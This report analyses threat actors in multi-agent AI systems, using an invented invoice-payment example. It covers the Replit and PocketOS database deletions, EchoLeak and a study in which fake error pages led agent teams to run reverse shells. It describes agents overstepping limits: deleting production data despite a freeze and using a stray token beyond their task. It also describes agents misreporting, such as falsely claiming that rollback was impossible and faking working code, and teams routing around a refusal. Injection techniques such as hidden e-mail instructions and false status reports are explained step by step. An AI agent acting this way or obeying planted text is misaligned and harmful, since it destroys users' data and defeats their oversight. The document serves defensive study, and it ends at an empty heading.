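# Threat actors in AI agent systems: faulty, compromised and malicious agents, infrastructure attackers and hostile human operators

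## Five kinds of adversary and the two questions that separate them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message. Companies and public bodies have begun to run agents in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input, and such a group can come to harm in several ways. An agent may make mistakes, an outsider may take it over, or its maker may have built it to do damage. An attacker may control the channels and machines on which all the agents run, and a person authorised to direct an agent may use it to harm someone. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability among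 the risks.

A defender has to know which of these problems they face, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary, starting with terms for the system under attack.

### The parts of an agent system

An agent works in a loop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this loop for agents that run computer clusters. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the model's input text at that moment), picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides it has met the goal. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment. Each result goes back into the context, so whatever a tool returns can influence the next choice. Many agents also carry memory between sessions, so a bad entry can remain after the task that produced it has ended.

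A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses a similar definition and excludes pipelines whose planning, criticising and checking steps all belong to one participant. It calls each participating agent a "principal", but this report uses the word in its more usual sense, for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Some systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Most have credentials, the passwords, tokens or keys that agents use to act on the outside world, and many require a human to approve certain steps.

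According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a human or a service account. When several agents pass a task along a chain, the log records the account rather than the agent, making it hard or impossible to tell which agent took a given action.

In an invented example, a firm uses three agents to process the invoices it receives by e-mail. The reader agent opens each invoice and extracts the supplier, order number, amount and bank account. The checker agent compares this record with the firm's orders and searches earlier messages to see whether the firm has already paid. The payer agent holds the bank credential and sends the money. The agents communicate through a message queue, a service that stores each message and delivers it to the next agent. The bank carries out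 transfers of up to €10,000 on the payer's signature alone. Larger transfers also need a finance officer's signature.

| Component | Can read | Can write | Can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Incoming e-mail and the invoices attached to it | Invoice records, to the queue | Nothing |
| Checker agent | Invoice records, the order file, past messages | "Match" or "no match", to the queue | Nothing |
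| Payer agent | Invoice records and the checker's verdicts | Transfer orders to the bank, receipts to the queue | Transfers |
| Message queue | Every message | Every message, with the sender's name on it | Nothing |
| Finance officer | The queue and the original invoices | Approvals and refusals | Transfers above €10,000 |

Anybody who knows the e-mail address can send text to the reader. The order file contains goods and prices but no bank account numbers, so the checker cannot tell the supplier's account from a thief's. The agents do not sign their messages, and the payer relies on the queue for the sender's name. The queue also keeps everything that passes through it, so it serves as both the agents' shared memory and the firm's audit trail. There is no orchestrator, since the steps always come in the same order.

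Yang and colleagues list six kinds of transition at which a system's security can change. This system already has all but collective commitment, such as a vote among several agents. An e-mail enters from outside (admission), a record passes from reader to checker (message transfer), and an old message influences a new verdict (state propagation). A "match" leads to a payment (authority transfer and action), which the officer can refuse (detection and intervention).

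### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes who may attack a system, what they control, what they want and which property the system must keep. Security engineers usually classify that property as confidentiality (only authorised people see the data), integrity (nobody alters the data undetected) or availability (the system works when its users need it). In the invoice system the main property is integrity, which here means that the firm pays each genuine debt once, to the supplier it owes, and pays nothing else. The record of who did what must also stay intact. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of how agents in a company delegate tasks, includes both irreversible financial actions and the audit trail among the assets in its threat model.

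*TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, has a typical threat model. The attacker wants to derail ordinary tasks or trigger harmful actions, and knows each agent's role and tools but not the internals of the language model. The attacker can inject content into prompts or the environment, corrupt one or more agents through their system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before any task), and add malicious tools.

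Writing down what the defender trusts is just as necessary. Podala Narasimha trusts the cluster's control software, the operating-system kernel, the identity provider and the gateway through which tool calls pass, but not the model or anything it reads. The resulting design may work well against a hijacked agent, but it offers no protection against an attacker who controls the gateway. A reader who skipped the list of assumptions would not know that.

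The number of agents under hostile control is another such assumption. *Bounded Agents* takes one compromised participant as its baseline. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that conventional security analysis makes the harsher assumption that all the machines an attacker has captured work together as a single adversary. In the invoice system, an attacker who controls only the checker can approve invoices but cannot invent them. Controlling the reader as well would let the attacker invent an invoice and then approve it.

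### Intent and access

The two most useful questions for deciding whom to stop and what to fix are what the actor intends and what the actor has access to. Other classifications are possible. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts adversaries by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, while *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks by their causal mechanism, regardless of the actor. Knowledge and persistence affect how much damage an attacker does, but they seldom change who the attacker is or where the defender should look.

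Intent here means whether an actor aims to cause harm, causes it as a means to another aim, or causes it by accident. A saboteur wants a firm to lose money, a thief causes the loss in order to take the money, and a faulty agent may cause it by misreading a decimal point. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede that the visible damage may be the same whatever the source of the intent, but they consider the source important in practice because it determines where to intervene. For example, hostile instructions from a human call for controls on user access, while harmful behaviour that a model has learned calls for monitoring or a change in its rewards.

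Access is what the actor can read, write, sign or execute in the system. Yang and colleagues warn that position alone does not determine what an adversary can do, because two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can alter messages, change shared memory or use a privileged tool. Access can also be indirect. In the invoice system, the reader agent cannot send money, but the payer sends money to the account number the reader writes.

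A defence against one kind of access may do nothing against another. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) surveys confidential computing, hardware protection that isolates a program's memory even from the machine's operator. Without it, a hostile operator can read and modify the memory of an agent's virtual machine and intercept its unencrypted traffic. But it doesn't stop an agent that follows a stranger's planted instructions from sending the same secrets out through its own tool calls.

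### The five classes

A faulty agent is a benign agent. It tries to do its assigned task, no attacker steers it, and it sometimes gets things wrong.

A compromised agent is one that somebody deployed in good faith but that an attacker now steers for some or all of its work. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. An attacker may need very little access to do this. In the threat model of *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the user is trustworthy, the agent's code is sound, and nobody can break into the agent's memory store or the user's account. The attacker can only send a message, such as an e-mail, with instructions hidden in it. If the agent saves those instructions to its memory, they continue to influence its work after the message is no longer in its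 context.

A malicious agent works against the system from the moment it joins, by design of its maker or owner. It has no earlier healthy state to which a defender could restore it. (Harmful aims that arise in training, without any maker or owner having wanted them, fit this definition badly.)

An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the message channel, memory store, model provider, host machine or software packages. The adversary does not need to control any agent.

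A human-operator adversary is a person who legitimately controls an agent, as its deployer, user or approver, and uses that control to do harm. Podala Narasimha's "low-privilege insider" is a modest example: a user who is allowed to make requests of the agent and tries to use it to get what their own permissions would not allow.

| Class | Intent | Access | Whom to stop, what to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
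| Faulty agent | Harm is an accident | Everything the agent's role permits | Nobody to stop; repair the agent, its instructions or its permissions |
| Compromised agent | Harm is the attacker's aim or means; the agent's owner wants none | At first only some input to the agent; after success, whatever the agent can do | Stop the outsider, close the way in, clean the agent and its memory |
| Malicious agent | Harm is an aim or means of the maker or owner | Everything the agent's role permits, from the first day | Remove the agent and pursue its maker or owner |
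| Infrastructure adversary | Harm is an aim or a means | A shared channel, store, provider, machine or package | Expel the attacker from that component and check whatever passed through it |
| Human-operator adversary | Harm is an aim or a means | Legitimate power to instruct, configure or approve | Stop the person and withdraw the rights; the agent may need no repair |

These classes are easier to tell apart if one imagines the hostile person gone. A compromised agent returns to its work once it is free of the planted text, including any copies in its memory. An agent that a hostile operator has misused will serve the next operator normally. A malicious agent carries on as before, because the harm comes from how somebody built it. The class describes the actor, not whichever component misbehaves. If an attacker rewrites messages in the queue and the checker draws a wrong conclusion from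 them, the attacker is an infrastructure adversary and the checker is working properly.

### Why a benign agent is on the list

A faulty agent can count as an adversary even when it is trying to help. Risk assessors outside AI already treat threats this way. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US standards agency wrote for federal computer systems, counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as threat sources alongside hostile attack. In its example, a server could go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Users lose the server in all five cases, and an organisation that planned only for attackers would underestimate how often that happens.

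Several writers on agents take the same view. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list "unintentionally misbehaving agents" as potential attackers, alongside states and criminal organisations. Podala Narasimha includes "benign failure", in which a model error, a hallucination (false output that the model presents as fact) or a feedback loop causes harm without any adversary. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a proposal for monitoring multi-agent systems, adds flaws in the design around the agents, such as vague roles and ambiguous tool permissions. The US government's request for information on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), lists uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens security alongside hostile attacks and planted backdoors. The defender has to withstand the agent's actions whatever the intent behind them, since a bank will not return a payment just because the agent made it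 without malice.

A faulty agent still differs from a hostile one. NIST estimates the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of an accident from historical evidence and other data. This is partly because of what NIST calls threat shifting, in which attackers notice a safeguard and change their timing, target or method to get around it. Past errors are therefore a fair guide to future ones if the agent and its tasks stay much the same, but past attacks may be a poor guide. Even error records need some caution, because an agent that persists with a task may try another route when a control blocks the first.

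Podala Narasimha reasonably argues that every control must hold even if an attacker has full command of the agent, regardless of what the agent "intends". For example, one proposed rule has the cluster itself refuse any request by an agent to delete a running application or reduce it to zero copies, which works equally well against a hallucination and an injected command. Such rules reduce the need to ask about intent but don't remove it, because an agent needs some permissions to be useful. An agent that makes payments must be able to pay, and a rule of this kind won't stop harm done within its proper permissions. Somebody then has to decide whether to correct the agent, cut off an outsider or dismiss a supplier.

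### One seat, several possible occupants

Position and intent vary independently. Suppose the checker writes "match" for an invoice that corresponds to no order. It is faulty if it confused two similar order numbers. It is compromised if the sender hid an instruction in the invoice, the reader copied it into its record, and the checker obeyed it. It is malicious if the firm bought it from a vendor who built it to pass every invoice from one supplier. In each case, the payer receives the same message, and the checker has the same access, which doesn't let it sign a transfer or change the account number.

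What a thief can do with the same intent depends on which component they control. A thief who controls the reader can replace a supplier's bank account with another, so that a genuine invoice triggers a payment to the wrong account. A thief who controls the checker still has to get a false invoice in through the mailbox. The payer is the most valuable component to control because it can send any number of transfers of up to €10,000 without an invoice, though larger transfers still need the officer's signature. A thief who controls the queue can forge both the invoice record and the "match", then delete the messages.

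A false "match" looks the same in the queue whether the checker was faulty, compromised or malicious. To find out which, the investigating officer has to search the original invoice for hidden text, rerun the checker on similar orders, and ask who built it.

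## The faulty agent: a coding assistant that deletes a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by "vibe coding". This means describing in plain language what a program should do and leaving an AI agent to write the code. He used an agent from Replit, a company that also hosts the apps its customers build. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, the live one that holds real data. No published account suggests that an outsider was steering the agent or that Replit had built it to do damage, so it was a faulty agent in the sense defined above.

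### The Replit incident

Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Fortune (2025) describes the instruction as a "code and action freeze" to protect production systems, and screenshots quoted in SFist (2025) include another instruction, to show every proposed change before making it. Both instructions seem to have existed only as text that the agent was supposed to follow. The agent still ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's own site.

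The agent doesn't appear to have needed a stolen password or special credential. Until the incident, Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a company announcement reproduced by PulseAugur. An agent with the ordinary access needed to build the app could therefore also delete real customers' records. In a post reprinted by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible.

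The agent's reports afterwards were only partly true. It admitted the deletion, called it a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and claimed to have "panicked". But it also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, so a user could have checked the agent's claim there. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. According to Gizmodo, the agent had also written a fake algorithm earlier in the project that made the app look as if it worked.

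Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He also announced separate databases for development and production, a staging environment (a copy of the app for testing), one-click restoration from backups, and a planning mode in which the agent can only chat, as NDTV reported. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separate databases were in beta within days, and Replit's current documentation describes them as running on different infrastructure. These measures limit the damage a mistake can do or make it easier to undo, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

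### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

A stronger model and stricter instructions did not prevent a similar accident nine months later. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

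The agent found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, which carried it out without requiring confirmation. The command deleted the production database in nine seconds and seemed to have deleted the recent backups too. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

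Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required and that the API deleted data immediately, but they disagree about the rest of the design. Crane writes that Railway's customers could not restrict a token to particular operations or environments, and that the backups were in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment, though he admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

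Both men have a commercial interest in their version, but Railway did recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirms this. A usable copy must therefore have survived, but Crane had no way of knowing that for more than 30 hours, and he had meanwhile restored a three-month-old copy. Railway has since changed the API so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through the company's website.

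When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its answer listed the safety rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane treats this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises more caution, since part of the story rests on a chatbot's report about itself. That caution seems right, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The command and the token are better evidence than the agent's explanation.

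### What a faulty agent can and cannot do

A faulty agent can do anything its permissions allow, and neither owner knew how much that was. The role an owner has in mind for an agent is a poor guide to its permissions. Crane thought his agent was working on a test system, but it could reach every credential stored in the files it could read.

The agent also acts faster than anyone can step in. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make the mistake worse while trying to fix it. The agent's reports of success or failure can also be false, so an owner who relies on them may miss the damage or choose the wrong remedy.

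A faulty agent does not choose the worst moment to do damage. It was bad luck that the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon before a busy Saturday. A saboteur with the same token could have waited for a holiday weekend and looked for the off-site backups first.

A faulty agent also does not study a defence in order to defeat it. The PocketOS agent did look for another credential, but only to get past an obstacle to its task, and a firm that removes the stray token has probably closed that route. An attacker who wanted the data deleted would try something else if the token were missing.

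It is harder to tell whether a faulty agent hides its mistakes on purpose. According to SaaStr, Replit's agent tried to conceal what it had done, and the fake algorithm certainly looks like concealment. Yet the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, and it is not reported to have tampered with the logs or the rollback function. An agent that produces convincing output when it cannot produce correct output would leave the same evidence, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. In either case, the owner needs to check the agent's claims against something the agent did not write. An agent that deceived its owner to pursue its own aim would no longer fit the definition of a faulty agent.

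### How teams of agents fail without an attacker

Both accidents involved one agent. In a multi-agent system, an error can also arise between agents that each do roughly what they should. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed count of such failures. The researchers collected 1,642 traces, the complete logs of an agent team's work on a task, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. Six human experts examined 150 of the traces and listed 14 kinds of failure. The experts agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, after reaching a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

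| Where the failure arose | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | About 44% | Ambiguous instructions or badly specified roles |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Agents that act on different understandings of the task |
| Verification of the result | About 24% | A final check that is missing or too shallow |

These percentages are shares of the failures found and don't measure how often a team fails. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier edition, based on about 200 traces, gave 42%, 37% and 21%, so the order stayed the same as the collection grew. Cemri and colleagues also found that clearer roles and better checks improved results, and they doubt that better models alone will remove these failures. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS fit that view, because in each case the agent made a bad choice, but a shared database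 or a token with excessive permissions made the consequences disastrous.

The traces come from older models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on 2026 models. Newer work has mostly refined the categories. For example, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the failures that occur when agents deliberate over several rounds. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how common these failures are.

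Comparing a team's ordinary errors with its errors under attack would require running the same team in both conditions. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It puts five agents in the simulated control room of a nuclear power plant. A senior operator is in command, two others run the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In any one run, a single language model plays all five roles. At each step the simulator recalculates six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, and the run ends as soon as the team loses one of them. Whether harm occurred therefore depends on the state of the simulated plant, not on another model's judgement.

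The attacker can only send messages, for example by posing as a manager or an equipment supplier, and has up to ten turns to push the team into a mistake. When Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, the teams lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. In a larger experiment with newly written attacks, the rate was 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

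Lee and colleagues treat unsafe actions that occur without an attack as baseline behaviour, separate from attack successes, but their paper does not report how often they occur. Its "no-guardrail baseline", with losses of 27.1% and 36.4% for the same two models, is the rate under attack with the optional safeguards switched off. The results therefore do not show how much of the damage the attacker added. This matters because half the configurations in the larger experiment begin with a coolant leak, which a team might mishandle on its own. Running those scenarios with no incoming messages would show how often that happens.

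### One model, the same mistakes

Faulty agents can make the same mistake without colluding. Two agents built on one model have learned from the same data, so they are likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If one does the work and the other checks it, the second may approve the error it is there to catch. The owner could take their agreement as confirmation that the work is correct or, after the damage, as a sign of collusion.

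A popular remedy for unreliable agents, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes, is to give several agents the same job and accept the answer on which they agree. If the agents' errors are not independent, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Discussion among the agents can make the problem worse. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view. It is safer to collect all the answers before any agent sees the others'.

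*NRT-Bench* offers some evidence on this point, though all of it comes from teams under attack. The safety adviser is meant to check the operators' decisions, but it runs on the same model as they do. With all other safeguards on and the plant starting in its normal state, adding the adviser cut losses for GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised them for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the GPT adviser vetoed them when it received the same messages. An adviser that shares the operators' weakness adds little protection and may give a bad decision more authority. These figures come from one configuration and one random seed, and Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

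Different models tended to fail on different attacks, and Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint. Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. This is roughly what chance would produce. If the models failed independently at the measured rates, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and almost certainly none would defeat all four. Independence is still useful to anyone choosing a checker. Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of all four models, any of which could veto an action, would have stopped every successful attack in the set, but they call this an upper bound. The calculation leaves out the panel's cost, the delay it would add and the sound actions it would block. The experiment also doesn't measure how often two copies of one model fail on the same session, because each model faced each session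 only once.

### Controls that fit this class

Fairly ordinary measures work well against a faulty agent if something other than the agent enforces them, because the agent is not trying to get around its controls. Crane argues that a system prompt is only advice and that the real limits belong in the tokens and the API. Abdelwahab, who disputes much else in Crane's account, also wants tokens that match the task and a way to undo destructive actions. Railway's own connection for agents limits the damage by offering a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

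Permissions are the natural place to start in the previous section's invoice system. The payer can send up to €10,000 to any account, though its job is to pay known suppliers. The firm could have the bank limit the payer's transfers to a daily total and to accounts on a list that the finance officer maintains. If the reader gets a digit of an account number wrong, the bank will almost always refuse the transfer. The drawback is some delay whenever the firm takes on a new supplier.

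Next, the firm can make payments reversible for a limited time. If the bank holds each transfer until the following morning, the officer can cancel a mistaken one at no cost, much as Railway's customers can now undo a deletion within 48 hours. Once the bank releases the transfer, the firm has to ask the recipient to return the money.

The checker is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it receives only the reader's record of the invoice, so it cannot detect that the reader has copied the account number wrongly. Running the checker on a different model would not change that. The checker would have to read the original invoice as well and extract the figures before receiving the reader's version. A simple program is better than either agent at catching some errors. For example, European account numbers contain two check digits, so a few lines of code will detect nearly every mistyped number.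 The firm should also compare the payer's receipts with the bank's statement each day, because a receipt shows only what the payer reported.

Retries suit faults that pass by themselves, such as a lost connection. If the reader fails to open an attachment, it can safely try again, because reading changes nothing. But if the payer sends a transfer order, the bank pays, and the bank's confirmation gets lost, trying again will pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, each order can carry a reference made from the supplier's name and the invoice number, and the bank can reject any second order with the same reference. The firm also needs to limit the number of attempts. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in real use, whose recurring causes include runaway loops and unlimited retries.

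The firm's message queue doubles as its audit trail, so one mistaken deletion there could remove both the data and the evidence of what happened to it. The firm should keep a second copy of its records in a store that no agent has credentials for, and somebody should practise restoring it. PocketOS had backups but for more than a day could not find out whether they still existed.

Backups cannot restore money that has left the account, but the money is easier to recover when the error was accidental. The list of approved accounts means that a misdirected payment goes to another of the firm's own suppliers, who will probably return it when asked.

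## The compromised agent: a document that takes over a team of agents

The agents at Replit and PocketOS caused damage without an attacker's involvement. An outsider can cause similar damage by writing something that an agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or an attachment. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) prepared files and web pages and asked teams of agents to open them. In many runs, the team then launched a program that would have given an attacker control of the user's computer.

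### How a web page reaches the agent that runs code

The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams. They ran AutoGen in three versions. In Magentic-One and Selector, an orchestrator decides at each step which agent acts next, and Magentic-One also keeps a ledger of the task's progress. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each AutoGen team had one agent for reading files, one for browsing the web, one for writing code and one for running it.

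The attacker in this threat model controls none of the agents and cannot instruct them directly. The attacker can only prepare content and wait for a user to send the team to it.

Agents in a team exchange data, such as the contents of a page, and what Triedman and colleagues call metadata (status reports, error messages and progress notes). The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what to do next. Both arrive as text, however, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. The hostile page contains text that looks like an error report and suggests a false workaround. The browsing agent passes this on. The orchestrator treats the error as real and looks for another way to finish the task. It then tells the code-running agent to open the attacker's file in a way that executes it. The attacker's code therefore runs even though the browsing agent, which read the page, has no permission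 to run code.

### How often the attack worked

In most tests the attacker's file contained a reverse shell, a short program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on the victim's. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it logged the attempt and stopped before launching the program. A success therefore means that the agents tried to run the code, which is firmer evidence than a judge's opinion that some output looked harmful.

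The table gives the success rates for a web page that led the team to download a file and then open it. The researchers tested three versions of the false error with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, so each figure is based on about 60 runs.

| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
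| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as average success rates of 45% to 64%, but its figures for individual models average between 49% and 77%. It appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files.

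How the attacker delivered the content made a large difference. When a single page held both the false error and the program, the AutoGen teams ran the program only about a fifth of the time. A screenshot with no machine-readable text worked in roughly a third of runs. The researchers also tried to steal personal data in CrewAI and succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and the source of the hostile text. Theft was more common with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini, probably because stealing data takes several steps and the stronger model completed more of them.

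All four models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current team would fail. The weakness the attacks exploit is hard to remove, because a team that ignored every error report would be much less useful.

### Why refusals did not protect the team

The researchers also asked the teams directly to run a reverse shell. With GPT-4o, the teams refused 72% of the time and never ran one. With GPT-4o-mini, they refused 86% of the time and complied in 6% of runs. With the Gemini models, they never refused and complied in about 40% of runs. The teams using OpenAI models usually refused the direct request, but ran a reverse shell after reading a hostile page.

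A model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and dividing the work among agents makes the harm hard to recognise. The browsing agent has only read a page, the orchestrator is trying to get past an error, and the code-running agent has received an ordinary instruction from its usual source, the orchestrator.

Sometimes an agent recognised the danger, but the attack went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note that nobody should execute it, but the code-running agent did. A system built to try alternatives when a step fails can treat an agent's refusal as a failed step and work around it.

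Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection, partly because three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. This report still counts it as prompt injection because the agents follow planted text. The comparison shows that false status reports worked where cruder wording failed, but resistance to three published templates is weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection in general.

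### The confused deputy

This kind of attack is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, collected statistics on its own use, so the company let it write files in its home directory. The compiler would also write debugging information to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it and the billing records were lost.

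A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler had some authority from the company and some from the user, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Similarly, the code-running agent gets its authority from the user but ends up using it for whoever wrote the web page.

Credentials and logs look normal after such an attack because permission checks test only whether a component is allowed to perform an action, and each component is. A log of one of the hijacked teams would show a user asking to see a file, an orchestrator handing out steps and the code-running agent running code. Nobody has stolen a password or logged in from an unfamiliar place. If the agents share one account, the log may not even show which agent acted. To find the attacker, an investigator has to trace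 what prompted the action, which an ordinary access log does not record.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not hand over one for the billing file without having it. Similarly, a request for a team of agents to summarise a web page could carry permission to read that page and nothing else, so no error message could lead the team to run code. This is harder for an open-ended request, because nobody knows in advance which permissions the team will need.

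### EchoLeak: the same weakness in a product

Triedman and colleagues attacked test systems in a laboratory, whereas EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies were already using to search their e-mail, files and chats. Copilot is a single assistant rather than a team of agents, but it has the same deputy problem. An outsider who could not query Copilot could still e-mail someone who could.

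Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. They sent an e-mail whose instructions seemed to address its human recipient, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the e-mail along with other documents. It would then follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The user's software automatically contacted that address to load a picture, which sent the information to the attacker.

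The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files and Teams messages. The user had to ask Copilot something but did not have to open the e-mail or click on a link, so the attack's finders call it "zero-click". The e-mail also contained an instruction that Copilot should not mention it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Every step used access that somebody had granted for a good reason. Copilot read only what the user was entitled to read, and the outgoing request went through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

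Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Both companies made it public on 11 June. Ravia adds that, as far as the finders knew, no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

No real attack using EchoLeak is known. Microsoft's disclosure said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was in the best position to know because it could examine its own servers, though it also had an interest in the answer. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves because the attack left so little for a victim to notice.

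Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection led to concrete data theft from a product in use. Since the only known theft was the finders' own demonstration, it is safer to treat EchoLeak as proof that such a theft was possible. It also had close predecessors. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a hostile e-mail could make Copilot collect data from the inbox, but the user still had to click a link to send it out. Willison (2025) counts about a dozen products with the same basic problem, which he attributes to combining access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

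Similar flaws have appeared since that fix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Stolen data would leave from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of the theft. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025, and there is no evidence that it had victims either. In 2026 Microsoft recorded another Copilot flaw, which it had already fixed, that could have let an outsider obtain information through injected commands.

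### Two wider tests from 2026

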